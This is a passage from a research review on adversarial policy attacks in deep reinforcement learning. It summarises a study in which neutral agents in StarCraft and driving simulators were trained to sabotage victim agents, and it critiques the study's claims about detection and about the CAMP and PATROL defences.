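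### Attacks through bystanders

A hostile agent can be a neutral party rather than an opponent or a teammate. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that take no direct part in the victim's task, such as extra units in a StarCraft battle or other cars on a road. Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's reward, they rewarded the neutral agents for damaging the victims and delaying their task. A neural network estimates this reward at each step from what the neutral agents can see.

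In four StarCraft scenarios, the attack cut the victims' win rate from 95–100% to 10% or less. In a driving simulator, the success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues did not repeat Gleave and colleagues' masking test, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the neutral agents confusing the victims and how much from their simply getting in the way.

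Peng and colleagues state that existing detection methods work only against manipulation of the environment and that none can detect their attack, but they did not run a detector to test this. They did test retraining the victims and two other defences, CAMP and PATROL, neither of which detects attacks. CAMP, which is meant to make agents robust to altered observations, left the victim with a 6% win rate in a one-on-one StarCraft battle. PATROL, which trains agents against adversarial policies, kept the win rate at 82% in the same battle, but it fell to 38% when they changed the number of attackers and retrained the attackers.

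Peng and colleagues' argument is reasonable for visual foresight, which they cite and which Lin and colleagues designed to find altered screens. But it doesn't account for detectors that monitor behaviour. The paper cites neither *Know Your Enemy* nor Kazari and colleagues' 2023 detector, although both had appeared two years earlier. Peng and colleagues also warn that using too many neutral agents could increase the risk of detection, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that detection is impossible.

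Kazari and colleagues' 2023 detector might still fail here, for a different reason. In the StarCraft tests, the neutral units moved completely at random while the victims were learning. If the detector learned from the same random movement, it would predict that all of a neutral unit's actions were equally likely, and every action would score 0 whether or not the unit was hostile. An LSTM classifier like the one in *Know Your Enemy* could have an easier task, because purposeful movement has a different pattern over time from random movement. But it would need to learn from examples of hostile neutral agents, and might then miss new ones.
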